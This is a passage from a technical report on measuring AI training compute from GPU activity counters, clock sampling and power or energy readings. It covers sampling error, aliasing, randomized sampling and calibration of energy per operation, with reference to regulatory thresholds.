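A provider needs the training software's configuration to work out how much to deduct for repeated operations, because a repeated multiplication keeps the Tensor Cores just as busy as an original one. If the chips had repeated the entire forward pass, the operations would have gone up by a third, the 26% would have become almost 35%, and the right deduction would have been a quarter. Many developers recompute only some of a model's layers, so a fixed deduction of a quarter would remove too much from their totals.

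## How sampling intervals and short bursts distort the total

The calculations so far assume we know a run's average activity and clock speed. But a meter reads each chip only every few seconds or minutes, and its operator has to infer what happened in between. That inference introduces two kinds of error, which behave very differently when readings add up over months.

Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, so it shrinks as readings accumulate and the errors cancel. Bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, so taking more readings doesn't reduce it. For example, a pollster who phones people at home during office hours will underestimate how many have jobs, no matter how many people he calls.

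### Random error over a long run

Suppose a chip alternates between working at a fixed rate and sitting idle. Its duty cycle, d, is the share of time it spends working. A meter takes n point samples at times unrelated to the chip's activity, recording 1 if the chip is working and 0 if it is idle. The average of these samples is an estimate of d.

A single score has a variance of d(1 − d), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of d(1 − d)/n. The square root of that is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing it by d gives the error as a share of the true total:

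relative error = √(d(1 − d)/n) / d = √((1 − d)/(dn)).

With many readings, about two thirds of estimates fall within this distance of the truth and 95% within twice the distance. For a chip with a duty cycle of 0.4 and one reading every 30 seconds, the error falls as follows:

| Time covered | Readings | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 27% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 11% |
| 1 day | 2,880 | 2.3% |
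| 1 week | 20,160 | 0.86% |
| 90 days | 259,200 | 0.24% |

Even one reading every ten minutes would reduce the error to about 1.1% over 90 days. Frontier training runs last weeks or months, so random error of this size is far smaller than the Commission's 30% margin.

Computer scientists met the same problem decades ago, when operating systems measured each program's processor time by checking which program was running at every clock tick. Liedtke (1995), in *A Short Note on Cheap Fine-grained Time Measurement*, derived a relative error of √(τ/t), where τ is the time between ticks and t is the processor time the program has used. This is the formula above without the factor 1 − d, because t/τ equals dn, the expected number of readings taken while the chip is working. Leaving out that factor slightly overstates the error. With ticks a millisecond apart, a program has to use ten seconds of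 processor time before the expected error falls to 1%. Liedtke therefore advised computing centres to bill annually any customer who uses one second a month. With readings 30 seconds apart, a chip has to work for 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days, to reach the same precision under his formula.

The formula applies to point samples, such as DCGM's clock readings, and approximately to averages over windows much shorter than the interval, such as NVML's "GPU utilisation". DCGM's tensor pipe activity is also an average, but if its windows follow one another without gaps, they cover the whole run and the activity has no sampling error.

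DCGM can still leave hidden gaps within a window when it alternates between groups of counters. CPUs share their counters in a similar way. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) measured an average error of 58% on an Intel processor when 35 quantities took turns on its counters, compared with runs that recorded four at a time. That figure comes from comparing readings moment by moment across separate runs, so the error in a total would probably be much smaller. A compute meter also needs only a few quantities, so its operator can reduce the problem by not requesting others.

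### Bursts

A burst is a period of intense work that is short compared with the sampling interval. Suppose a chip is idle except for one burst of b seconds, and the meter takes a point sample every Δ seconds, where Δ is longer than b. If the timing of the burst has nothing to do with the timing of the readings, a reading falls within the burst with probability b/Δ. The meter then records a full interval of work, Δ seconds. Otherwise it records none. The expected record is

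(b/Δ) · Δ = b,

which is correct. But an individual record is always wrong. For a 2-second burst and readings 30 seconds apart, the meter records 30 seconds of work one time in 15 and nothing the other 14 times. The variance of the record is Δ² · (b/Δ) · (1 − b/Δ). Taking the square root and dividing by b gives

relative spread = √(Δ/b − 1).

In this example the spread is √14 (about 3.7) times the length of the burst. This follows from the earlier formula, with a single reading and a duty cycle of b/Δ.

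Over N independent bursts, the spread shrinks by a factor of √N, so reducing it to 5% takes 14/0.05², or 5,600 bursts. If the bursts come at irregular times, averaging one a minute, that takes about four days. At one an hour, it takes 233 days, which is longer than most training runs.

Averaging each reading over one second instead of taking a point sample only reduces the spread from 3.7 to 3.4. Reading the chip every five seconds reduces it to 1.2, and 600 bursts are then enough. For a threshold, the share of the total that comes from bursts matters as much as the spread. If bursts account for 2% of a run's operations, a 50% error in measuring them shifts the total by 1%.

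Work that lasts longer than the sampling interval is easier to measure. With a 30-second interval, a 95-second job spans either three or four readings, so the meter records 90 or 120 seconds. Liedtke points out that chance affects only the time left over after the whole intervals, which is five seconds in this case.

GPU activity can fluctuate a great deal within a few seconds. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of how fully jobs use the chips in a cluster, compares readings of SM activity taken every ten seconds, every second and every 100 milliseconds. The fastest readings show rapid swings and deep troughs that mostly disappear at the slower rates. Traffic on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, is also very bursty. The study aims to find spare capacity for other jobs, so it has to track when activity rises and falls. A compute meter only has to measure the total, which can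 be the same even when slower readings smooth out the swings.

### Chips that work in step

The formula requires independent readings, and readings from chips in the same training run are not independent. A cluster of 1,024 chips supplies 1,024 times as many readings as one chip, but they cannot all count towards n. If they did, the error in the ten-minute example would fall from 27% to below 1%.

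In a common arrangement, each chip processes part of a batch of data, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next step. They therefore compute and wait at about the same times. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) describes a case in which all GPUs finish their share of a step before work outside the GPUs is complete, and then sit idle until the next step begins. If a meter reads 1,024 such chips at the same moment, the readings are all the same and no more informative than a single reading.

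Real chips are rarely in perfect step. If the correlation between any two of m chips is ρ, then m simultaneous readings are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,024 chips and a correlation of 0.5, that is two. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces them to 91, and adding more chips could never raise the number above 100.

This hardly matters over 90 days, because one chip's readings alone bring the random error down to 0.24%. In spot checks and short runs, however, an operator who ignores it might quote an error many times too small. It also changes the burst count, since a burst across the whole cluster at the same time counts as one towards the 5,600, not as 1,024.

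### Rules that decide when a job is running

Some monitoring programs start recording only after they detect a job. Suppose a program polls the chips every 1.5 seconds and recognises a job once two polls in a row find them active. The program misses all work that lasts less than 1.5 seconds, because two polls cannot fall within it. It detects a 2-second task one time in three, and every task of three seconds or more.

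The program records at most two seconds of work for each 2-second task it catches, so nothing makes up for the tasks it misses, unlike in the burst example, where occasional 30-second records made up for missed bursts. If a cluster ran only isolated 2-second tasks, the total would be at least two thirds too low, no matter how many tasks it ran.

If a meter starts recording only at the second active poll, which comes on average 2.25 seconds after a job starts, it misses over a fifth of the work in a ten-second job. The same loss is negligible for a job that lasts a month, so this rule could pass every test on long training jobs and still miss a large volume of short ones. Storing all readings and using the rule only to label them would fix this.

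### Missing readings

Monitoring systems also lose readings, for example when a network connection fails or a machine restarts. If 5% of readings are missing at random and the meter stores them as zeros, the total is 5% too low. DCGM returns false zeros when an operator requests readings too often, and these lower the total in the same way.

Gaps can be far larger than 5%. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early warnings of hardware failure, the monitoring software collected readings every 60 seconds, but the median interval was 600 seconds after the researchers filtered and aligned the data. Some of the loss may come from this processing rather than the monitoring. Still, if nine out of ten readings were missing and a meter counted them as zeros, it would lose 90% of the total.

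Averaging the valid readings and applying the result to the whole period removes this bias if the chips were about as busy during the gaps as at other times. However, having fewer readings increases the random error. Losing nine tenths of them roughly triples it, which over 90 days would still leave it near 1% in the earlier example.

Filling gaps with the average of the valid readings is inaccurate if the gaps tend to occur when machines are unusually idle or busy. A crashed machine does no training, so using the average would count operations it never performed. A machine might also fail to send readings because it is overloaded, in which case the average could be too low. An operator who doesn't know which applies can calculate both extremes. Suppose 5% of readings are missing and the rest show an average utilisation of 40%. If the chips were idle throughout the gaps, the true average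 is 38%. If they ran at their peak, it is 43%. The total is therefore between 5% below and 7.5% above the estimate from the valid readings.

### Multiplying separate averages

Bias can also arise even when every reading is correct. OFU multiplies activity by clock speed, and the two often change together. Suppose a chip spends half its time on heavy matrix multiplication, with a tensor pipe activity of 0.8, and its power limit holds the clock at 1.2 GHz. In the other half it waits for data, with an activity of 0 and a clock of 1.8 GHz. The tensor pipes are active for 0.8 × 1.2 billion = 0.96 billion cycles per second in the busy half and none in the other, so the true average is 0.48 billion cycles per second.

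An operator with only monthly averages would see an activity of 0.4 and a clock of 1.5 GHz. Multiplying them gives 0.60 billion active cycles per second, which is 25% too high. This figure follows from the definitions and is not a published measurement.

The general relation between the two calculations is

mean(A · f) = mean(A) · mean(f) + cov(A, f),

where A is the activity, f the clock frequency and cov their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. Multiplying the two averages leaves out the covariance. In the example it is −0.12 billion, exactly the size of the error.

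Multiplying the averages can also give a total that is too low. The previous section's example had a chip that worked at 1,800 MHz for half of each minute and dropped to 345 MHz while idle. If its activity was 0.8 during the busy half, the true average is 0.72 billion active cycles per second, but multiplying average activity by average clock speed gives only 0.43 billion, about 40% too low. Some software makes activity and clock speed change together by design. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* presents a system that looks for bottlenecks during training and adjusts the GPUs' clock frequencies to save energy.

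The solution is to multiply each activity reading by the clock for the same period and average the products, as Pedersen and colleagues did for their 608 production jobs. The problem does not arise in this form within a single window, because DCGM reports activity as a share of cycles rather than time. If one window covered both halves of the 25% example, 0.48 billion of 1.5 billion cycles would be active. The activity reading would be 0.32, and 0.32 × 1.5 GHz gives the right answer.

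However, DCGM supplies a point sample of the clock, not its mean over the window. In the example, the sample would be 1.2 or 1.8 GHz, making the product 20% too low or too high. These errors cancel over many windows if the sample is equally likely to fall in either half.

### NVIDIA's clock-sampling experiment

Pedersen and colleagues read the SM clock of an H100 a thousand times a second while the GPU multiplied large matrices without a break. Under this steady load, the clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz and a standard deviation of 32 MHz. A single reading therefore typically differed from the mean by 2.4%, and at worst was 15% too high or 11% too low.

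These figures also put an upper bound on the covariance error. As a share of the product of average clock and average activity, the error cannot exceed the clock's relative standard deviation multiplied by the activity's. At a duty cycle of 0.4, the activity's relative standard deviation is 1.22, so a clock that varied no more than this one could cause an error of at most about 3%. The 25% error in the example requires a clock that changes far more between work and waiting.

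To measure the effect on OFU, Pedersen and colleagues ran 16-bit matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds and read its activity and clock once a second. They kept only every fifth, tenth, twentieth or thirtieth reading and compared the resulting OFU with the OFU from the full set. They tested three matrix sizes and a workload that switched between the largest and the smallest every ten seconds. The table gives the 95% range of the deviation in percentage points of OFU.

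| Interval | 4,096 rows | 8,192 rows | 16,384 rows | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | ±0.01 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 | ±0.03 |
| 10 seconds | ±0.04 | ±0.13 | ±0.18 | ±0.06 |
| 20 seconds | ±0.07 | ±0.15 | ±0.06 | ±0.15 |
| 30 seconds | ±0.03 | ±0.18 | ±0.22 | ±0.17 |

The largest deviation, 0.22 points, is 0.4% of an OFU of about 55%. Random error alone would produce a deviation of similar size. A typical error of 2.4% per clock reading falls to 0.24% when averaged over the 100 readings that remain at 30-second intervals, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.26 points. The comparison is rough because the 2.4% comes from a different chip. The deviations in the table do not grow steadily with the interval, which suggests that they are rather uncertain.

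Pedersen and colleagues conclude that noise from clock sampling causes no material error as long as the readings span at least several minutes. The experiment supports this for a chip that is always busy. It is a weak test for bias, because the 1-second baseline also consists of point samples of the clock, which can change several times within a second. If those samples tended to fall at unrepresentative moments, the thinned-out readings would share the error and the comparison would not reveal it. The workload also had no idle phases and ran on one GPU, which never had to wait for others. A stronger test would compare 30-second readings with a clock recorded a thousand times a second during real training, including its pauses.

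Pedersen and colleagues also advise against intervals longer than 30 seconds because DCGM's tensor pipe counter averages over at most 30 seconds. They warn that a longer interval gives an average of averages and compounds the error. If each reading covers only the latest 30 seconds, a meter that reads once a minute misses half of the activity. The random-error formula then applies to the activity as well, and the total depends on the timing of the readings.

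### Readings in step with the training loop

The experiment's alternating workload came close to testing this sensitivity. It spent ten seconds on each of two matrix sizes, so its cycle repeated every 20 seconds, and readings taken at that interval could all have fallen on the same size. The deviation was still only ±0.15 points. Both sizes kept the chip busy, so it probably made little difference which one was running when a reading was taken.

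Training often alternates between computing and waiting, which can make a sampled total very inaccurate. Suppose each training step takes exactly five seconds, and the chip computes for four of them and waits for one. A meter that takes a point sample every 30 seconds samples the chip once every six steps, always at the same point in the step. If that point falls in the four seconds of computing, the meter records the chip as always busy, and the total is 25% too high. If it falls in the second of waiting, the meter records no work at all. After 90 days, the formula for independent samples would wrongly put the error at 0.1%, because these samples are not independent.

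This kind of error is called aliasing. It can affect OFU even when activity readings have no gaps, because the clock speed is read only at single moments. In the example with clocks of 1.2 and 1.8 GHz, readings that always fell in the busy half would make the total 20% too low. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports aliasing in power readings too.

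An exact match rarely lasts for weeks. If the steps took 5.01 seconds instead of five, each reading would come 0.06 seconds earlier in the step than the one before. The readings would pass through the whole step in about 42 minutes and then start again. Over 90 days, the average would be almost right, but the utilisation figure would rise and fall about every 42 minutes although the work had not changed.

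Mike Spreitzer at IBM had a server doing constant work, but its reported processor use rose and fell periodically. In *Reported CPU utilization of network server doing constant work* (2002), he traced this to two clocks that both ticked every 10 milliseconds. One governed the computers that were sending requests, and the server used the other to sample its own activity. As the clocks drifted relative to each other, the samples caught more of the work at some times than at others.

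Aliasing is less likely to distort the total for a long run than for a ten-minute check, because step lengths normally vary and steps drift relative to the readings. Neither effect is guaranteed, so an operator who relies on them has to verify that they are present. For instance, if a program starts steps on a timer and the readings follow the same timer, the steps may not drift relative to the readings.

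### Reading at random times

Operating-system designers dealt with aliasing by taking readings at irregular times. The solution that helped Spreitzer came from *A Randomized Sampling Clock for CPU Utilization Estimation and Code Profiling* (McCanne and Torek, 1993). A comment in *kern_clock.c*, part of the core of the Unix-like operating system NetBSD, describes a separate timer for estimating resource use, which the system randomises to avoid aliasing if the hardware allows it.

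Liedtke proposed still taking one reading in every interval, but at a random moment within it. This works even for tasks much shorter than the interval. A program that runs for two microseconds in every millisecond, always just after the tick, would never appear in regular readings because it would finish before the next tick. Random readings would estimate its processor time to within about 1% after an hour and 23 minutes.

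A result from queueing theory explains why random timing can work whatever pattern the activity follows. In *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, Wolff (1982) considered customers who arrive at a queue according to a Poisson process, in which an arrival is equally likely in every second, regardless of how long ago the last one was. Wolff proved that the share of customers who find the system in a given state approaches the share of time the system spends in that state, provided that share of time settles to a fixed value in the long run. A meter's readings correspond to the customers. If a chip computes for 80% of the time, about 80% of a large number of readings taken at such random times will fall while it is computing, even if its steps are perfectly regular.

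The theorem requires that future arrivals, which here are the meter's readings, do not depend on what the system has done so far. A monitoring program that postponed its readings while the chip was busy would violate this condition. It would record the chip as idle too often, and taking more readings would not correct the error.

Engineers who measure internet traffic adopted the idea. Paxson (1998), in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, recommends Poisson sampling in general and explains how to generate the times. For an average gap of 30 seconds, a computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and waits

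−30 · ln(U) seconds

before the next reading. A draw of 0.5 results in a gap of 21 seconds and a draw of 0.05 in one of 90 seconds. To prevent the duration of each reading from delaying those after it, the operator can draw up the whole schedule in advance.

The long gaps between some readings are a drawback on NVIDIA's chips. When the gaps average 30 seconds, 37% of them exceed the longest period over which DCGM averages activity. Paxson mentions an alternative in which all gaps between zero and a fixed maximum are equally likely. With a maximum of 30 seconds, the average gap would be 15 seconds. Another option is to measure activity over consecutive windows of equal length, so that none is missed, and to read the clock at a random moment in each window to avoid aliasing.

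Later research supports such alternatives. Roughan (2006), in *A Comparison of Poisson and Uniform Sampling for Active Measurements*, confirmed that regular readings can give a biased average if they are in step with the system. He also calculated that Poisson sampling needs more readings for the same accuracy, though the increase was small compared with the normal effect of changes in network load. Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*, found in simulations that several other schedules also produced the right average when measuring did not disturb the system, and that Poisson sampling did not have the smallest variance.

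Researchers disagree about whether random timing makes much difference in practice. *Poisson versus periodic path probing* reports measurements between 23 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. In almost all sessions, the difference between randomly timed (Poisson) and regular readings was insignificant. This is weaker evidence for a compute meter, because traffic on an internet path comes from many unrelated users, while a training run may repeat nearly the same step for weeks.

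An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard describes a milder approach, which takes regular readings in runs of limited duration that start at random times. A single random start would not help with steps of exactly five seconds, because every reading would still fall at the same point in the step. Restarting the schedule at a random moment every hour would give about 2,160 independent sampling points in 90 days. For a chip that computes for 80% of each step, this reduces the error to about 1%, even if all the readings within each hour fall at the same point.

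In a large cluster, the meter can estimate the share of time spent computing faster if it gives each chip its own random offset within the sampling interval. With 1,024 synchronised chips and a 30-second interval, the readings spread over six training steps instead of all falling at one moment. A single round of readings then gives an estimate to within about 2%, without increasing the number of readings.

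## Estimating operations from power and energy

An inspector can also estimate a chip's operations from its power draw. Every operation uses energy, so a cluster's energy use during a run depends partly on how many operations it performs. The inspector can measure power outside the chip, with a meter on the supply, without tensor pipe readings or access to the training software. Converting energy to operations is harder, however, because the energy per operation depends on much more than the number format.

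### From watts to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

P = r · F + P0

- P is the chip's power in watts, or joules per second.
- r is the energy per operation in joules.
- F is the rate of work in operations per second.
- P0 is the overhead, which includes leakage, idle draw and cooling.

The relation follows from the way transistors use energy. Switching a circuit between 0 and 1 charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage. Let S be the total capacitance of the circuits, α the share of it that switches in an average clock cycle, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. The switching power is then α · S · V² · f. If the chip performs q operations per cycle, then F = q · f, and replacing f with F/q gives

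r = α · (S/q) · V².

A higher clock frequency does not in itself increase the energy used per operation, but it usually requires a higher voltage, which does.

Over a run of T seconds in which a chip uses E joules, the number of operations is

C = (E − P0 · T) / r.

Suppose 8,000 A100s run for 90 days at an average of 300 W each, of which 80 W is overhead. The remaining 220 W per chip amounts to 1.37×10^13 joules across the cluster. If the meter's operator assumes an r of 1.4 picojoules (1.4×10^-12 joules) per FLOP, the estimated total is 9.8×10^24 FLOP. If the true value is 1.2 picojoules, the chips performed 1.14×10^25 FLOP, which puts the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold instead of below it. Reading the power every millisecond instead of every minute would measure the energy more precisely, but the estimate would still be 14% too low.

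The overhead needs measuring too. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew from 62.9 W, before any program had started using it, to 96.2 W, just after heavy work. A 33.3 W error in P0 would shift the total in the example by 15%.

An operator can also easily subtract the idle power twice. For one 16-bit multiplication, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.77 picojoules per additional operation. Dividing total energy by total operations gave about 1.16 picojoules, because that figure includes a share of the idle power. An operator who subtracted the idle power and then divided by the larger figure would underestimate the number of operations by about a third.

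### Why the energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory arrangement. They knew the exact number of operations and read the energy used from the chip. The table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest energy per operation when only one factor changes.

| Factor | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit floating-point to 8-bit integer) | 13.5 |
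| Data values | 1.88 |
| Distance of the data from the arithmetic units | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Number format matters most because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and let the chip perform more operations per cycle. The ratio of 13.5 overstates the problem for most training, since ordinary 32-bit work on an A100 runs on the general-purpose units instead of the Tensor Cores. With the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy per operation, including idle power, still varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

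Software can also change the number format without the developer rewriting anything. NVIDIA's library can replace each 32-bit multiplication with nine 16-bit ones that together give a similar result. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that, on a GB200, this took less than half the time and was about 40% more energy-efficient on average for matrices with at least 2,048 rows. A meter calibrated on ordinary 32-bit multiplication would record almost 30% fewer operations after the switch, although the chip had performed about nine times as many.

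The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data, because a circuit uses switching energy only when its bits change. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that power rose as neighbouring values in a matrix became more varied, and dropped sharply when the random entries were all replaced with the same number. In one measurement reviewed in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), an A100 drew 67% more power with random matrices than with constant ones, while working 4% more slowly. It therefore used about 74% more energy per operation for the same multiplication. Gregersen and colleagues found that power changed by almost 40% with no measurable change in speed.

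Real training data are neither constant nor perfectly random, so the variation within an ordinary run is probably smaller. But the effect still matters for padding, because the zeros that fill incomplete tiles keep the Tensor Cores as busy as real data do while using less energy. An operation count estimated from power should therefore include less of the padding than one estimated from OFU, though it is hard to tell how much less.

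Energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage, so a 10% increase in voltage raises it by 21%. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on recent chips the voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum clock speed. A value of r measured at one clock speed can therefore be wrong at another.

Moving data uses energy even when it adds no time to the computation. Liu and colleagues examined a large 8-bit multiplication on NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 chip. With the default software, moving data while the Tensor Cores were working used 17.9% of the energy. A redesigned program cut this to 12.6%. Memory distance made little difference in the A100 test because that multiplication reused each number many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work that spends most of its time fetching data.

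### Chips at their power limit

Large matrix multiplications often push a chip to its power limit, which is about 1,000 W on the B200. The chip then lowers its clock and voltage to keep within the limit, so the power reading stays almost flat while the speed depends on how much energy each operation needs.

Liu and colleagues' redesigned program used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library and finished the same multiplication 5.2% faster, although it needed slightly more clock cycles. Both programs drew about the same power, so a meter with a fixed r would have recorded the same rate for both and missed the gain in speed. If a chip spends most of its time at its power limit, power readings indicate how long it was busy but little about how fast it was working.

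A more detailed model by Liu and colleagues can account for these effects. It adds up the energy of each type of event, including arithmetic and data transfers, and scales it by the square of the voltage in that part of the chip. With measured event counts, the model predicted energy on the B200 with a mean error of 0.69%, against 7% to 36% for earlier models. But a meter has to do the reverse calculation, from energy to operations, and many combinations of arithmetic and data movement use the same energy. If the meter had the event counts, it would not need to estimate operations from power.

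### How a GPU measures its power

Most modern NVIDIA GPUs measure their power with a shunt resistor, which has a very small known resistance and sits in the path of the supply current. Dividing the voltage across the resistor by its resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. A small processor on the board turns these measurements into the figure that nvidia-smi displays.

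What that figure covers depends on the update period, which is the time between new values, and the averaging window, which is the time each value covers. If the window is shorter than the period, part of each period goes unmeasured. Taking readings more often doesn't fix this, because the chip returns the same value until the next update.

NVIDIA's documentation did not make these gaps clear, so Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, worked them out by experiment. They tested more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models. On each, they ran a program that alternated between heavy work and idleness at a controlled rate. When the program's cycle matched the update period, an RTX 3090, a gaming card, gave a steady reading halfway between high and low, because its window covered the whole period. The A100's reading swung up and down, so its window covered only part of the period.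 They then calculated the window length that best reproduced the recorded pattern.

| GPU and reading | Update period | Averaging window | Share of time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 and V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |
| RTX 3090, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |

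These shares assume that a program collects every new value. A meter that reads an A100 once every 30 seconds measures only 25 milliseconds out of 30,000, or less than 0.1% of the run. For the reasons in the previous section, these readings can still give an accurate average over several weeks if the work is not synchronized with them.

### Tests against an external meter

Yang and colleagues compared the chips' power readings with those from a meter between the power supply and the GPU that recorded 5,000 values a second. When they ran the same program four times on an A100, for 325 milliseconds in all, the nvidia-smi readings ranged from 80 to 200 W. With a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, matching the update period of the readings, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%.

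They also measured the energy of nine more realistic programs, among them image recognition and language processing. Running each program once and accepting the readings gave an average error of 39.3%, and errors of up to about 70%. Their improved procedure had four parts:

- Repeat the program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds.
- On chips with gaps, insert eight short delays so that the windows fall on different parts of the work.
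- Carry out four separate trials with random pauses between them.
- Discard readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to correct for the delay in reporting.

This cut the average error to 4.9%. The paper's widely quoted 35% improvement is the difference between the average errors before and after, about 34 percentage points. In the best case, the improvement was 65 points.

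Most of that improvement matters little for a training run, because a month of training contains far more than 32 repetitions and the first second of readings makes no difference to the total. The delays help only against aliasing, which rarely lasts for weeks.

The remaining 5% matters more because it does not shrink with time. It comes mainly from the shunt resistors, whose true resistance differs slightly from card to card. NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found an error of roughly 5% of the reading, which is 35 W on a chip drawing 700 W. On any one card, reported power was almost perfectly linear in true power.

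That linearity lets calibration remove much of the error. If a sensor reads 5% too high, the measured energy of the run, the overhead and the calibrated value of r are all 5% too high, and the error cancels in the formula for C. This works only if the operator calibrates each card with its own sensor. With a single calibration for the whole cluster, the errors of thousands of cards may average out, but not if a batch of resistors is off in the same direction.

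### Later drivers and chips

NVIDIA drivers released since March 2023 offer an "average" power reading over one second and an "instant" reading, although the A100 has no separate average. On most other chips of the A100's generation or later, the default is the one-second average. Yang and colleagues' tests show that the A100's default reading is an average over 25 milliseconds, whichever driver is installed. NVIDIA's documentation, however, describes the default on the A100 and older chips as instantaneous, and *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) repeats this description.

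It is less clear how much of the H100's runtime its power readings cover. The default reading is a one-second average, but Yang and colleagues count the H100 among the chips whose power is measured for only a quarter of their runtime. Both can be true if the one-second figure averages ten 25-millisecond windows. *PowerSensor3* (2025) points out that new "instant" values arrive only about ten times a second.

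Power readings are less reliable on the GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU, because they cover only a fifth of the GPU's activity and the "instant" reading includes the CPU's power. Yang and colleagues did not test Blackwell chips, so an operator would have to repeat the experiment on those chips before relying on their power readings.

*FinGraV* (2024) found similar limits in an AMD GPU that averages power over one millisecond. The measurement error was 80% for a matrix multiplication much shorter than that window and 20% for a longer one. A month-long total would average over such errors, but they could make a calibration based on short tests inaccurate.

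### Energy counters

Many data-centre GPUs also have a cumulative energy counter. The difference between two counter values does not depend on the timing of the readings in between, unlike a total summed from power readings. Wassermann and colleagues used the counter this way, reading it once a minute for four weeks on 208 H100s.

NVIDIA's counter gives the energy used since the driver was last reloaded, according to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025). An operator who stored only the first and last values would miss the energy used before a reload. With a reading every minute, the operator would miss at most a minute's energy per reload.

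Researchers disagree about how far to trust the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes it as integrating in hardware and "exact for the purpose". *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) calls naive use of it unreliable on the A100 and H100, because the sensor measures power during only about a quarter of the runtime. The warning is reasonable, since a counter cannot add up energy that its sensor never measured. But the evidence behind it is Yang and colleagues' 35% figure, which comes from adding up power readings over short programs and is not a direct measurement of the counter's error.

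*MelT* (2026) compared the counter with sampled power multiplied by time and found that they agreed to within 1%. This supports the arithmetic, but the test repeated one steady task, for which gaps between samples hardly matter. Both figures probably came from the same sensor and, if so, would share any error in its resistor. A comparison with an external meter during real training would be more informative.

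Some supercomputers have energy counters outside the chips. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* reports that tests during product development validated these counters to within 5% on one HPE Cray system and 1% on another. The counters measure electricity before its final voltage conversion, so they read slightly higher than the sensors on the chips. The total for a machine also includes its network cards. An operator would have to count this extra energy as part of the overhead.

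Even a perfect counter supplies only E, so it cannot correct an error in r.

### An estimator on two V100s

An experiment in 2026 tested how well power predicts operations when the operator calibrates it on similar work. The researcher connected two V100s, trained small language models on them and read each chip's power twice a second. The estimator also used the activity of the chips' memory and the amount of data they exchanged over NVLink. In its basic form it was

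C = (E_net − e_mem · M − e_link · L − P_extra · T) / r

where E_net is the energy above idle, M the data moved to and from memory, L the data sent between the chips, and e_mem and e_link their energy costs per unit. P_extra is any further overhead that appears while a job is running. This is the earlier formula with data movement taken out of r and given its own terms.

The researcher tried 91 configurations, which differed in features such as the model's width, number of layers and passage length. The researcher dropped three that kept the GPUs busy less than 80% of the time, as measured by nvidia-smi, and ran each of the remaining 88 ten times. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, calculated the true number of operations from the dimensions of the matrices.

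The researcher calibrated the constants on a random two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the remaining third, then repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error on test configurations |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, removing two of the estimator's signals made it more accurate. One likely reason is that the memory signal was poor. This signal shows how often the memory interface was active, and the researcher converted it to an amount of data by assuming the maximum transfer speed. Removing only the NVLink signal left the error at 15.1%.

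The neural network used all three signals, the length of the run and several ratios between them. It could capture nonlinear relations that the formula treats as linear, such as energy per operation changing with average power. But it learned from fewer than 60 configurations, and the test configurations came from the same family, so its advantage might not carry over to a different kind of training.

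Infrequent readings probably caused little of the error. Each V100 reading is an average over 10 milliseconds, so two readings a second covered only 2% of the time, but the random error from this shrinks over a run. The error from differences in r between configurations doesn't shrink, because a developer normally trains a model in one configuration for weeks. If the calibrated r is 10% off for that configuration, the total will also be about 10% off. Even with the best estimator, half of the errors were larger than the median of 10.4%.

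The figures leave out mistakes in detecting when a job starts, because the researcher tested accuracy on recordings of complete runs.

### The earlier Jetson test

The same researcher had previously tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from NVIDIA that draws at most 25 W. That test randomly split 21 configurations 200 times, each time using 14 for calibration and seven for testing. The mean absolute error was 4.5% and the mean signed error was −0.4%, so there was hardly any overall bias.

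The Jetson result looks much better than the V100 result, but a mean error and a median error are not directly comparable, and the Jetson test covered a narrower range of models. In 59% of the splits, at least one of the seven test configurations was off by more than 10%. That is close to the 57% expected if the same two of the 21 configurations were always that far off. The method may therefore work badly for a few kinds of model despite its low average error, and a provider with such a model would get inaccurate estimates.

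### How far the results carry over

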